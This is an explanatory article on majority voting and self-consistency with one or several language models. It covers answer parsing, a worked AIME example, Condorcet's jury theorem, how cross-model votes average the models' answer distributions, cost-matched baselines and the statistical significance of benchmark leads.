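# Majority voting across different language models: how it works and when it beats the best single model

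## Drawing several answers and taking the most common one

Majority voting is a way to get a more reliable answer from a large language model by asking it the same question several times and keeping the most common final answer. The method suits questions with short, checkable answers, especially mathematics problems. The attempts can also come from two or more different models, in which case the method is called a cross-model vote and the models are its members. Whether such a vote does better than its best member alone depends partly on the details of the basic procedure, starting with why a model gives different answers to the same question.

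### Why the answers differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, produces nearly the same text on every run. Drawing each token at random according to the probabilities produces a different text each time. Each token influences all the later ones, so a small early difference can lead to a different solution method or to an error such as a dropped minus sign.

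A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. It is a number $T$ that divides the scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At $T=1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged, and higher values flatten them. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to $p$. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists both among the common ways to generate varied texts in parallel. Voting experiments tend to use moderate temperatures. In *Best-of-∞* (2025), for example, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada ran most of their eleven models at 0.6.

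### From a written solution to a vote

Each sample is a page or more of reasoning, but only the last line counts in the vote, so the prompt specifies a format for the answer. Komiyama and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A small program (a parser) then reads only the box.

The parser also has to recognise that 1,000 and 1000 are the same number. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's Minerva model, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) strip out units, currency signs and formatting. They then use SymPy, a computer algebra library, to check whether the difference between the model's answer and the reference answer simplifies to zero. This identifies equal values written differently, such as $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$. They did this for grading, where the algebra step added about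 one percentage point of accuracy. Counting votes requires the same care, because otherwise votes for the right answer are split between the different ways of writing it.

A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) shows the whole procedure. Positive numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy

$$\log_2\frac{x}{yz}=\frac12,\qquad \log_2\frac{y}{xz}=\frac13,\qquad \log_2\frac{z}{xy}=\frac14,$$

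and $|\log_2(x^4y^3z^2)|$ equals a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms. The task is to find $m+n$. Write $a$, $b$, $c$ for the logarithms of $x$, $y$, $z$. Adding the equations in pairs gives $-2a=7/12$, $-2b=3/4$ and $-2c=5/6$. Halving these gives $a=-7/24$, $b=-3/8$ and $c=-5/12$, so $4a+3b+2c=-25/8$ and the answer is $25+8=33$.

Suppose that eight samples from one model end as follows (the endings are invented, but the slips are ones that a solver could make):

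| Sample | How the solution ends | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 29, having left out the halving and reached 25/4 | 29 |
| 3 | "m + n = 33" | 33 |
| 4 | 35, having swapped the exponents 4 and 2 and reached 27/8 | 35 |
| 5 | 29, with the same slip as sample 2 | 29 |
| 6 | 33 | 33 |
| 7 | 25/8, without the final addition | none: AIME answers are whole numbers |
| 8 | breaks off at the length limit | none |

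The count is three for 33, two for 29 and one for 35, so the vote returns 33. If $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the extracted answers, the winner is $\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$, the value of $a$ that matches the most samples. Three votes out of eight is a plurality rather than a majority. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) uses the stricter term, plurality voting, but most of the literature uses "majority vote" for choosing the most frequent answer, whatever its share.

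Small choices can change the result. A parser that failed to merge "m + n = 33" with "33" would leave 33 and 29 tied at two votes each. The treatment of samples 7 and 8 also matters. Komiyama and colleagues discard answers that their parser cannot read, and they note that this helps some of the weaker models. Even with correct parsing, the two answers would have tied at three votes each if sample 4 had also ended at 29. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) breaks ties at random, which would give the right answer half the time here. *COMED* (2026), a paper on combining several models, breaks ties in favor of the answer that appeared first, which here happens to be 33.

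### Measuring the result

Three measures recur in this literature. Single-sample accuracy is the chance that one sample, taken alone, is right: three in eight for the problem above. Voted accuracy is the share of questions on which the winning answer is right. Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ samples is right, and many papers write it pass@k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it by drawing $N$ samples for each of $Q$ questions, counting the $C_i$ correct ones on question $i$, and computing

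$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right).$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $N$ are all wrong. With eight samples and three correct, pass@2 is $1-10/28$, or about 64%. No method that picks from the samples can be more accurate than coverage, and matching it requires picking a correct sample whenever there is one. The selection loss is coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answer.

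Most of the numbers come from five tests. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes of the GSM8K and MMLU-Pro test sets, and Komiyama and colleagues describe the other three tests.

| Test | Questions | Content | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | grade-school word problems | a number |
| MATH-500 | 500 | competition problems, a subset of the larger MATH set | numbers, fractions, vectors and other expressions |
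| AIME | 30 a year | an invitational contest for strong high-school students | a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level | one of four options |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 14 subject categories | one of up to ten options |

One AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a two-point lead on a single year's paper is less than one question. GSM8K is now mostly of historical interest. Komiyama and colleagues left it out because it was too easy for their models, none of which had more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The answer format also affects voting. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests often doesn't rise steadily with more samples. They hypothesize that wrong answers to open questions are spread over many values, while wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are concentrated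 on a few options.

### Where the method came from

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named the single-model version self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Shortly before, researchers at Google had shown that a model does better on reasoning problems when worked examples in the prompt lead it to write out its steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They had used greedy decoding, which gave one solution per problem. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts but sampled 40 solutions instead and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid solutions that reach its one correct answer, whereas faulty solutions are less likely to lead to the same answer.

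On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain depended on the model already having some ability. UL2-20B, a much smaller model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Both comparisons set 40 samples against one, so they show how much extra computation could improve accuracy, but not that voting was the best way to use it. The team also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to its own solution, and got 74.1%, no better than a plain count. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) later tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none beat the plain count by a statistically significant margin.

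Later in 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the gains from voting level off quickly for Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text. On the MATH problems, 64 samples per question gave 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with very many samples, and on GSM8K 16 samples were enough. Coverage kept rising with more samples. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% on MATH with a single greedy solution and 43.4% with a vote over 256 samples, but at least one of the 256 was right on 84.5% of the questions, a selection loss of 41 points. Some of those solutions reached the right number by bad reasoning. After checking a selection by hand, the team estimated that coverage counting only sound reasoning was above 68%. They explain that a vote estimates the model's most common answer, which a moderate number of samples settles, while coverage grows from rare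 answers that a vote ignores.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues extended the same comparison to far more samples per question, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage on 128 MATH problems rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest accuracy gain from any of their practical methods for choosing an answer, including voting, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

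All of these models are far behind current ones, so their percentages are out of date. The gap between the two curves carries over to newer models, because the explanation for it doesn't depend on a model's age.

### Longer reasoning and more samples

Voting is one use of test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use it: extending or refining one line of reasoning, or generating several candidate answers and combining them. Developers have put great effort into longer reasoning since 2022, and today's reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for voting to correct.

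*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* compared a model with and without its reasoning chain. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help the model three times as much without reasoning as with it. With reasoning, the model was wrong less often, so the set of problems where the spread of answers decides the vote was smaller by a factor of 2.7. The remaining errors were also more concentrated, which makes them harder to outvote.

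Voting can still improve accuracy. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI (anyone can download its parameters), scores 74.4% on AIME 2025 with one sample and approaches 90.0% with voting as the number of samples grows. But more samples help only on problems where the correct answer is already the model's most likely one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA-Diamond problems for small models from two families, 56.6% of the problems for one and 65.7% for the other.

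### Bringing in other models

Sampling one model again cannot remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time, but a different model might not make it. Developers train on different collections of text and with different methods, so their models may go wrong in different places. *Two Sample Sizes* raises the possibility that they favour different wrong answers to the same question. In the AIME problem, one model might usually leave out the halving and arrive at 29, while another usually swaps the exponents and arrives at 35. Pooling their answers would split the wrong votes between 29 and 35, while the correct votes would all go to one answer. But models also have a lot in common, including training on much of the public web, and a mistake that all the members share will win the vote as easily as a correct answer.

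Voting across models works almost the same way as voting with one model. Komiyama and colleagues choose a model at random for each sample, with a set probability for each model, and count all the answers together. *COMED* compares a pool of models with a single model using the same total number of samples, which is three times the number of models in the pool. It either splits these samples among the models or draws them all from one.

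Several related methods also use more than one model or more than one answer. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the multi-model methods by whether they combine models before, during or after text generation. Voting happens after generation. Routing happens before it, by picking one model to answer each question. In a debate, the models read each other's answers and revise their own, whereas the members of a vote work separately. Reward-model selection has a separately trained model score every answer and returns the top-scoring one, even if it appeared only once. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting instead where such scoring is resource-intensive or unreliable. Fusion has another model write a new answer from the existing ones, which may differ from all of them.

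In an early trial of cross-model voting, reported in an appendix to the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues combined one greedy answer each from PaLM-540B and LaMDA-137B, an older Google model. The pair scored 36.9% on GSM8K, while PaLM alone scored 56.5% and LaMDA alone scored 17.1%. Two voters with one answer each can only agree or tie. If ties are broken at random, the pair's expected score is the average of the two models' scores, which is 36.8% here and close to the observed result. Beating that average takes a third model or several samples from each model.

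## Which answer a vote settles on, with one model and with several

A vote across several models can correctly answer a question that each of them gets wrong alone, and it can also get a question wrong that one of them had right. Both outcomes follow from how often each model gives each answer. The theory starts with an eighteenth-century theorem about juries, whose premises need some changes before it applies to language models.

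### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. The theorem assumes two things about the voters:

- competence: every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half;
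- independence: knowing that one voter is right tells nothing about whether another is.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

To see why it rises, add two voters to an odd group of $n$. They can change the result only if one option was ahead by a single vote. If the wrong option was ahead, two right votes overturn it, and if the right option was ahead, two wrong votes do. The first event is more likely when $p$ is above one half. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the net change in the majority's accuracy $P_n$:

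$$P_{n+2}-P_n=(2p-1)\binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{\frac{n+1}{2}}$$

With $p=0.6$, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 64.8% and a majority of five 68.3%. If $p$ is below one half, the factor $2p-1$ is negative, so each added pair of voters makes the majority less accurate.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply the theorem to panels of AI systems in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases. But the researchers point out that real AI advisers are rarely independent or equally accurate, and that a model's average score on a benchmark is not its probability of being right on a particular question. A model that scores 70% might always be right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A majority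 vote among samples from that model would then also score 70%, regardless of the number of samples.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general conflict between the independence and competence premises. Jurors who hear the same lying witness tend to be wrong together, so their votes are not independent. One can restore independence by considering only votes cast in those exact circumstances, including the lying witness. But the competence premise must then hold in those circumstances, and jurors misled by a witness are probably wrong more often than right.

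A language model's samples on a given question are independent, because each is a fresh draw from the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using five separate sampling sessions with one small model, and found a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts at the same question. Samples from different models are also independent for a given question, provided the models work separately. Two models can still favour the same wrong answer, and how often they do has to be measured.

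The other premises do fail, because the models in a cross-model vote differ in accuracy, each is wrong more often than right on some questions, and most mathematics problems have far more than two possible answers.

### More than two possible answers

Having many possible answers helps. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. Suppose each voter independently picks option $j$ with probability $p_j$, and the correct option has the highest probability. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Each voter's probability of picking the correct option doesn't need to exceed one half. If there are $k$ options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, any probability above $1/k$ is enough.

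The proof uses the law of large numbers. With enough voters, each option's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable option wins. The number of voters needed varies widely, as some of List and Goodin's calculations show. Each entry is the probability that the correct option wins outright.

| Probability of each option, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
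|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% | near 100% |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% | near 100% |

In this example, with 51 or more voters, a group whose members are right 35% of the time does better than one whose members are right 40% of the time, because the first group's most common wrong answer gets only 20% of the votes. In a large group, the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer matters more than how often each voter is right.

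If a wrong option is more likely than the correct one, the chance of a correct result goes to 0 instead. If $r$ options, including the correct one, tie for most likely, the chance goes to $1/r$. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives these limits and adds that plurality voting is never less accurate than requiring a strict majority, since an option with more than half of the votes always has the most votes.

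### One model sampled many times

Applied to self-consistency, the theorem says what a vote converges to. Let $p_q(a)$ be the probability that a model answers question $q$ with $a$, and let $c_q$ be the correct answer. As the number of samples grows, the vote returns the model's most likely answer. Over a benchmark of $Q$ questions, its accuracy approaches

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max_a p_q(a)=c_q\bigr],$$

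the share of questions on which the most likely answer is correct. This is the large-sample limit. Single-sample accuracy is a different average, $\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q p_q(c_q)$, and one does not determine the other. On AIME 2025, Komiyama and colleagues found that MetaStone-S1-32B starts from almost the same single-sample accuracy as GPT-OSS-20B, 74.7% against 74.4%, but its estimated limit is 80.0% instead of 90.0%, a difference of three questions out of thirty.

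Bay and Yearick call the limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value. They measured it on MATH-500, using 256 published samples per question from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small Meta model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems where most samples were wrong but disagreed with each other. Requiring a strict majority would have lost all of those answers.

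They also analysed the samples that Brown and colleagues had published for GSM8K. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time with one sample. If it had had a 77% chance of being right on every question, Condorcet's theorem would predict that a majority vote over thousands of samples would almost always be right. The vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%, because a wrong answer was the most common one on about one question in eight.

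On those questions, extra samples do harm, because one sample has some chance of being right and a large vote has almost none. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, showed how this can affect a whole benchmark. They ran votes with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on four tests in multiple-choice form. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. They sorted the questions into easy ones, which a vote with unlimited calls gets right, and hard ones, which it gets wrong. On one easy question, the model answered correctly 67% of the time. On one hard question, it answered correctly 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. More calls raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones.

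A small calculation reproduces the rise and fall. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Samples | Accuracy on easy half | Accuracy on hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 17.4% | 58.7% |
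| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy on the easy questions gets close to its maximum within a few samples, because 85% is far from one half. Accuracy on the hard questions falls more slowly from 40%, so overall accuracy rises at first and then falls. With 65% and 10% in place of 85% and 40%, overall accuracy first dips slightly, from 37.5% to 37.3% at three samples, and then climbs towards 50%. Chen and colleagues found both patterns in simulations with these pairs of values. They also showed that a small set of questions with known answers can be enough to estimate the best number of calls.

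It is less clear how much of this applies to mathematics, because wrong answers to open-ended questions are probably more scattered. Komiyama and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's voted accuracy rose between 10 and 100 samples on all four of their tests, including the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond. However, average accuracy on a test can rise even when accuracy on some of its questions falls.

### Several models: averaging the distributions

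The step from one model to several is short. Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $a$ to some question, and let $w_i$ be its weight, meaning the share of samples that come from it. The weights add up to 1. Picking a model at random with these probabilities and then sampling it gives answer $a$ with probability

$$\bar p(a)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(a).$$

So a cross-model vote behaves exactly like self-consistency on a single imaginary model whose answer distribution is the weighted average of the members' distributions, and everything in the previous part applies to it. In particular, the vote converges to the answer with the largest $\bar p(a)$, as Komiyama and colleagues note. Drawing a fixed number of samples from each model, in the same proportions, leads to the same limit.

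The following three cases use the AIME problem with the three logarithms, whose answer is 33. The percentages are invented. The two models have equal weight, and their other answers are each too rare to affect the vote.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Average | Vote in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Different mistakes | 33: 40%, 29: 45% | 33: 40%, 35: 45% | 33: 40%, 29: 22.5%, 35: 22.5% | 33, correct |
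| (b) Same mistake | 33: 40%, 29: 45% | 33: 40%, 29: 45% | 33: 40%, 29: 45% | 29, wrong |
| (c) One firmly wrong member | 33: 50%, 29: 30% | 33: 10%, 29: 70% | 33: 30%, 29: 50% | 29, wrong |

When the two models make different mistakes, each fails alone because it gives its wrong answer 45% of the time and the correct one only 40%. Averaging them leaves the correct answer at 40% and halves each wrong answer to 22.5%. Adding more models would reduce the wrong answers further. If each of $M$ models gives the correct answer with probability $c$ and a different wrong answer with probability $e$, the equal-weight vote succeeds, given enough samples, whenever $c>e/M$. Four models could then get a question right even if each gave the correct answer only 20% of the time and its most common wrong answer 70% of the time.

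When both models favour 29, the average is the same as either model alone, so mixing them doesn't help. Each model is still 40% accurate, as before. Predicting whether a mixture will help therefore requires knowing which wrong answers the models give, as well as how accurate they are.

In the case of the firmly wrong member, the mixture can lose a question that Model A alone would get right. The correct answer, 33, leads by 20 points in Model A's samples, but 29 leads by 60 points in Model B's, so an equal mixture settles on 29. If Model A supplies a share $w$ of the samples, the correct answer gets $10+40w$ percent of the vote and the wrong one gets $70-40w$, so 33 wins only if Model A supplies more than three quarters of the samples. A weight that suits this question may be a poor one for others.

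In the limit of many votes, a mixture beats its best member on a benchmark if the questions that only the mixture gets right outnumber those that only the best member gets right.

### Two facts about any mixture

The first fact is that *if an answer is the most likely one for every member, it is also the most likely one for any mixture of them*, which limits where gains and losses can occur. Suppose that $p_i(a)\ge p_i(b)$ for every member $i$ and every other answer $b$. Multiplying by the nonnegative weight $w_i$ and summing over the members gives $\bar p(a)\ge\bar p(b)$. If the inequality is strict for some member with a positive weight, it is strict for the mixture too.

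A mixture gets a question right if every member's top answer is correct and wrong if all members share the same wrong top answer, whatever the weights. In the limit, the mixture's result can differ from its members' only on questions where their top answers differ. On those questions, the mixture's top answer may not be any member's top answer. When the models made different mistakes, Model A's top answer was 29 and Model B's was 35, but the vote returned 33.

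The second fact concerns a single draw. *With one sample per question, no mixture is more accurate than its best member.* If $A_i$ is member $i$'s single-sample accuracy over the benchmark, then a mixture with fixed weights has accuracy

$$\sum_i w_iA_i\;\le\;\max_i A_i,$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. This is a lemma of Komiyama and colleagues, who conclude that one draw should always come from the best model. Two draws with random tie-breaking do no better, as the pairing of PaLM and LaMDA illustrated, so mixing can pay only through voting with three samples or more. The argument also depends on using the same weights for every question. Routing can beat the best member with a single answer, but only if it picks a suitable model often enough.

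### One vote per model, or many samples per model

"Voting across models" can mean several procedures, which can give different answers to the same question. One is to take a single sample from each model. Another is to sample each model many times and give each model one vote, for its own most common answer. A third is to sample each model many times and count every sample as a vote. The averaging formula describes the third procedure but does not fully describe the other two.

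When models make different mistakes, a vote across them can give a very different result from a vote among one model's answers. Suppose three models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Each model has a different wrong answer, and the remaining answers never match.

- If each model votes once for its most common answer, all three votes go to wrong answers and the correct one gets none. The accuracy is zero.
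- If each model contributes one sample, the correct answer wins with two or three votes 35.2% of the time. Another 43.2% of the time it has one vote in a three-way tie, which it wins one time in three. The total is 49.6%. Three samples from just one of these models would give 41.5%.
- If every model contributes many samples and all of them count, the correct answer has 40% of the votes against 15% for each rival, and the accuracy approaches 100%.

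The difference also appears in real data. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. With one greedy answer per model, a plain vote scored 63.0%. When each model instead voted for the most common of its eight sampled answers, the score was only 63.1%. Counting all eight answers from each model raised it to 71.4%.

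Most of that gain came from questions on which at least one model's greedy answer was correct but the correct answer did not have the most votes outright. Accuracy on these questions rose from 6.2% to 37.2%. Where the correct answer had led outright, accuracy fell slightly, from 100% to 96.8%. Such a loss can happen when two models give the right answer slightly more often than a wrong one, say 45% of the time against 40%, and a third gives that wrong answer 90% of the time. With one vote per model, the right answer wins two to one, but averaging the percentages across the models gives 30% for the right answer and about 57% for the wrong one.

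Two details limit what this experiment can show about mathematics. First, only 120 of the questions were GSM8K problems with written solutions; for the rest, the samples came from the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters, without any reasoning. Second, the best single model scored 75.0%, higher than even the full count with equal weights.

### What a limited number of samples changes

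Real votes use perhaps eight or forty samples, and the limit can be a poor guide to these. How quickly a vote approaches it depends on the gap between the two most likely answers. If their probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, Feng and colleagues show that the chance of $x$ samples producing a different winner from the limit is at most about

$$e^{-mx},\qquad m=\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2.$$

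They proved this for one model, but it carries over to a mixture sampled at random, since such a mixture acts as one model.

In the case of different mistakes, Model A alone gives its most common wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. That makes $m\approx0.0015$, so it could take about 2,000 samples for the vote to settle on the wrong answer with 95% certainty. The mixture gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 22.5% of the time, so $m=0.025$ and the vote could take about 120 samples to settle on the right answer. With 40 samples, a normal approximation puts the vote's chance of being right at roughly 37% for Model A alone and 88% for the mixture, compared with 0% and 100% in the limit.

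Mixing models can also reduce the number of samples a vote needs, even when it doesn't change the answer the vote settles on. Suppose that two models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and a different wrong answer 35% of the time. A vote using either model alone eventually settles on the correct answer, but the bound guarantees this with 95% certainty only after about 1,800 samples. In an equal mixture, each wrong answer's share falls to 17.5%, and 65 samples are enough. Mixing can also increase the number of samples needed when one model is very reliable. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 5% of the time needs about 6 samples by the same bound. If it is mixed equally with a model that gives the correct answer 40% of the time and that same wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote needs about 32.

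A narrow win in a small vote is weak evidence that the winning answer is right, whoever the voters are. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that fourteen independent voters, each right 70% of the time on a two-option question, produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time. When the votes split 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. Some disagreement is normal even among very accurate voters. In their example of twenty advisers, each right 90% of the time, each side gets at least two votes about 61% of the time.

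Over a whole benchmark, voting approaches its limit much more slowly than the exponential formula suggests, because the top two answers are usually nearly tied on some questions. Feng and colleagues show that under plausible assumptions about these near-ties, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{x}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Their measurements on questions with open answers also followed a power law. A mixture and a single model can approach their limits at different speeds, so their ranking at eight samples may be reversed at eighty.

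## What it means to beat the best single model, and where mixtures have done so

The same mixture of models can beat its best member by several points in one comparison and lose to it in another. The result depends on how many attempts the best member gets, what the attempts cost, and whether the researchers picked that model before or after seeing the test scores. Some mixtures have won strict comparisons, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and many of the tests have too few questions to measure such leads reliably.

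### Four baselines

Researchers compare a cross-model vote with at least four alternatives:

- **The best member with one sample.** The vote's lead here includes everything gained by drawing more answers. A vote among the best member's own answers might gain as much.
- **The best member with self-consistency, at the same number of samples.** Both sides now get the same number of attempts, so a lead must come from mixing the models or from the rule that combines them.
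- **The best member with self-consistency, at the same cost in tokens or money.** Models differ in price and in how much they write, so equal samples rarely cost the same.
- **A stronger model outside the pool, at the same cost.** This matters to anyone who could simply pay for a better model.

A mixed vote and a single model can use the same number of samples at very different costs. Suppose model A charges 1 cent per answer and model B charges 4 cents, so a vote with eight answers from each costs 40 cents. If B is the better model, sixteen answers from B cost 64 cents, so the comparison favours B. If A is the better model, sixteen answers from A cost only 16 cents, so the comparison favours the mixture, because 40 cents would have bought forty answers from A.

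Many methods look good only when they use more tokens than the baseline. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested seven methods that make extra calls to a single model, such as asking it to criticize and revise its own answer. One written solution might take 300 tokens, while a debate between three copies of the model over two rounds might take 2,500, enough for about eight separate solutions. With the same number of tokens, none of the seven methods beat sampling the model repeatedly and taking a vote in any of four settings, and they did significantly worse in six comparisons. These methods used one model at a time, so the result doesn't carry over directly to mixtures, but a mixture can also benefit from using more tokens than the baseline.

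A mixture can also cost much more than the best single model without scoring higher. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and found that a vote among all of them scored 88.0% and cost 10.2 times as much as the best one alone, which scored 88.3%.

### Picking the best model before or after the test

The model with the highest score on a test is usually good and also a little lucky on those questions. A user doesn't have the test scores in advance, so they would choose a model by its earlier results and would sometimes choose the wrong one. Researchers who compare the vote with the top scorer on the same test are therefore using a harder target than the model a user would have chosen.

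Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models (4,060 groups) and compared each group's vote with its best member on 453 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered once, and a vote counted as correct only if at least two of the three models were right. When the best member was picked on the same questions used for the comparison, 9.95% of the groups beat it. When it was picked on a random half of the questions and compared with the vote on the other half, the figure rose to 16.15%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same change raised the figure from 4.68% to 12.81%. These percentages cover every combination of strong and weak models, so they don't give the odds for a carefully chosen group.

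Choosing the *group* on the test questions has the opposite effect and makes the vote look better than it is. Twelve models can form 495 groups of four, and some will do well by chance. In *From Small to Large*, the best of these groups scored 89.4%, which is 1.1 points above the best single model, and cost 3.1 times as much. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark for bioengineering, reports a similar search. Its best group of five scored 92.5%, against 90.0% for the best single model, a difference of about nine of the 359 questions. One of the five was Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a very small model. It may have supplied useful votes on a few questions, or it may have been lucky, and there is no way to tell which from the same 359 questions. *BioEVAL* therefore treats the 2.5 points as an upper bound on what its search could gain.

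Both problems disappear if researchers use one set of questions to choose the best member and the group, and another to compare them. Kim recommends this, and a few of the studies below come close to it.

### Why thirty questions settle little

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions on which exactly one of them is right show which is better. Let $b$ be the number that the vote gets right and the best member gets wrong, and let $c$ be the number for which the reverse holds. The vote's lead on $n$ questions is $(b-c)/n$. McNemar's test asks how often a split at least as uneven as $b$ to $c$ would occur if each of these questions were equally likely to favour either side, like a fair coin toss. In its exact form, with $b>c$, the answer is

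$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. If the vote loses no questions, gaining five gives a $p$ of 0.0625 and gaining six gives 0.031. If it loses one question, it has to gain eight, and if it loses two, it has to gain ten. On a single year's AIME, the vote therefore needs a net lead of at least six questions out of thirty, or 20 percentage points. A lead of one question, or 3.3 points, is far too small to be significant.

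Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired formula, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, typically requires 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Even with the paired test, it takes 1,028 questions, more than 34 years of AIME papers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a moderate correlation (0.3) between their results.

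*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests on video questions, gives a convenient approximation for the smallest lead that a test can detect with 80% probability. If exactly one of the two systems is right on a share $d$ of the questions, this lead is about $2.80\sqrt{d/n}$. Applied to the tests in this literature, it gives:

| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable lead, $d$ = 10% | Smallest detectable lead, $d$ = 20% |
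|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | none | none |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

The entries for AIME are "none" because the formula gives 16 and 23 points, but the lead cannot exceed $d$. Even on MMLU-Pro, the largest test, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten models were too small to resolve at this standard.

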